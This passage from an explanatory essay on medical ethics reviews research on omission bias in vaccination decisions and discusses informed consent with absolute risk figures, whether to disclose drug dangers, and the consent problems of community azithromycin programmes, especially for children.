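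Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, argue that the earlier studies showed neither that people are generally reluctant to vaccinate nor that such reluctance would be a bias. When they surveyed 103 students and 192 other adults, a clear majority in both groups chose to vaccinate even when the vaccine and the disease were equally risky. Baron and Ritov, in *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*, responded with new data and a review of the criticisms, including evidence that some people are biased towards action instead and that people may simply favour whatever is normal.

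The wider tendency to judge harmful acts more severely has held up better. FORRT's *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, part of a database of replications, lists a 2020 study of 313 people that replicated a 1991 experiment in which participants thought it more immoral to harm someone by acting than by failing to act. The experiment did not involve vaccines, so it does not settle the dispute with Connolly and Reb. In *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, Asch, Baron and colleagues (1994) surveyed parents about the whooping cough vaccine and linked omission bias to their vaccination decisions. However, they sent the survey to 200 subscribers of a magazine that had printed articles for and against the vaccine, who were not a typical group of parents.

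None of these experiments can show by itself that the reluctance is irrational, because that depends on whether causing harm really is worse than allowing it. Ritov and Baron do argue against the reluctance. If someone must either kill 5 people or let 10 die, and chance picks the victims from the same population, everyone is twice as likely to die if that person does nothing, so everyone would want them to act. This is the argument from better prospects again, and it is convincing under the same condition, that everyone shares the risk, so it would not persuade the carriers of the marker.

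Reluctance can also be sensible when the risk is uncertain. The experiments removed this uncertainty by giving participants the vaccine's exact death rate, whereas parents usually have only an official's word that serious side-effects are rare. A parent who demands a wide margin of benefit may be allowing for the chance that the official is wrong.

### What someone should know before agreeing

If an adult understands the odds and accepts the drug, that largely answers the objection that a doctor imposed the risk. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Scanlon values such choices because people want what happens to them to depend on their own decisions, even though they sometimes choose badly.

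The people at 0.4% risk in the opening example each have a 1-in-500 chance of benefit. A doctor should tell them that, of 1,000 similar people, 4 would fall ill without the drug and 2 with it, and that the drug would seriously injure 3. The doctor should give these numbers instead of saying that the drug halves their risk. On those figures, the drug is worth taking only for someone who thinks the injury is less than two thirds as bad as the disease, and the doctor can't know whether a patient thinks so without asking.

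The patient also needs to know how uncertain the figures are, especially for harms too rare for a trial to detect. They need to know whether a test could show that they are at special risk, which symptoms mean they should stop the drug, and what would happen if they waited. If part of the benefit goes to other people, the doctor should say so, since many patients would accept a small risk for their neighbours but would want to know they were doing it.

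Fully informing people about a drug's dangers can lead to more deaths. In the 2% population, if a frank leaflet led 1,000 of 10,000 people to refuse the drug, there would be 3 fewer injuries but 10 more cases of disease. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses a similar choice between removing hazardous waste secretly and issuing warnings that will tempt some curious people to come and look. The philosopher Rahul Kumar argues that even if secrecy led to fewer injuries, everyone has reason to object to officials who hide information because they think the public cannot handle it. Hiding a danger also carries a practical risk, because people who find out may refuse the next drug the health service offers, even one they badly need.

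### Community programmes and children

Consent is weaker when health workers treat a whole community. A team that visits hundreds of households in a few days has little time to explain a 1-in-500 chance to each one. A ministry or a village chief may agree to the programme, but neither can accept a risk of injury for a resident in the way the resident could. Refusing may be awkward in front of neighbours, and it may not protect the person who refuses, since resistant bacteria from an azithromycin programme can reach families who turned the drug down.

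Children can't consent, so parents decide for them. Adults may take an unwise risk with their own health, or take a risk only for other people's sake, but parents have much less right to do either with a baby. A programme for children should therefore improve each child's own prospects, as far as anyone can tell, and not just the total for the community. Azithromycin seems to meet this standard in Niger, where older children who take it may protect babies and are also less likely to die themselves.

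A drug that mainly protects others is harder to justify. Parents could reasonably accept a very small risk to their child if their child is safer because other children take the drug, but the exchange is unfair if one group of children bears most of the risk.

Planners also have to decide how much weight to give harm to people who can't judge it for themselves, such as young children. Asking parents in the communities concerned would be better than borrowing weights from patients in another country. When the expected benefit only just exceeds the expected harm, there is a good case for not treating children, because a small error in the figures could mean that the drug does them more harm than good, and they had no chance to refuse it.
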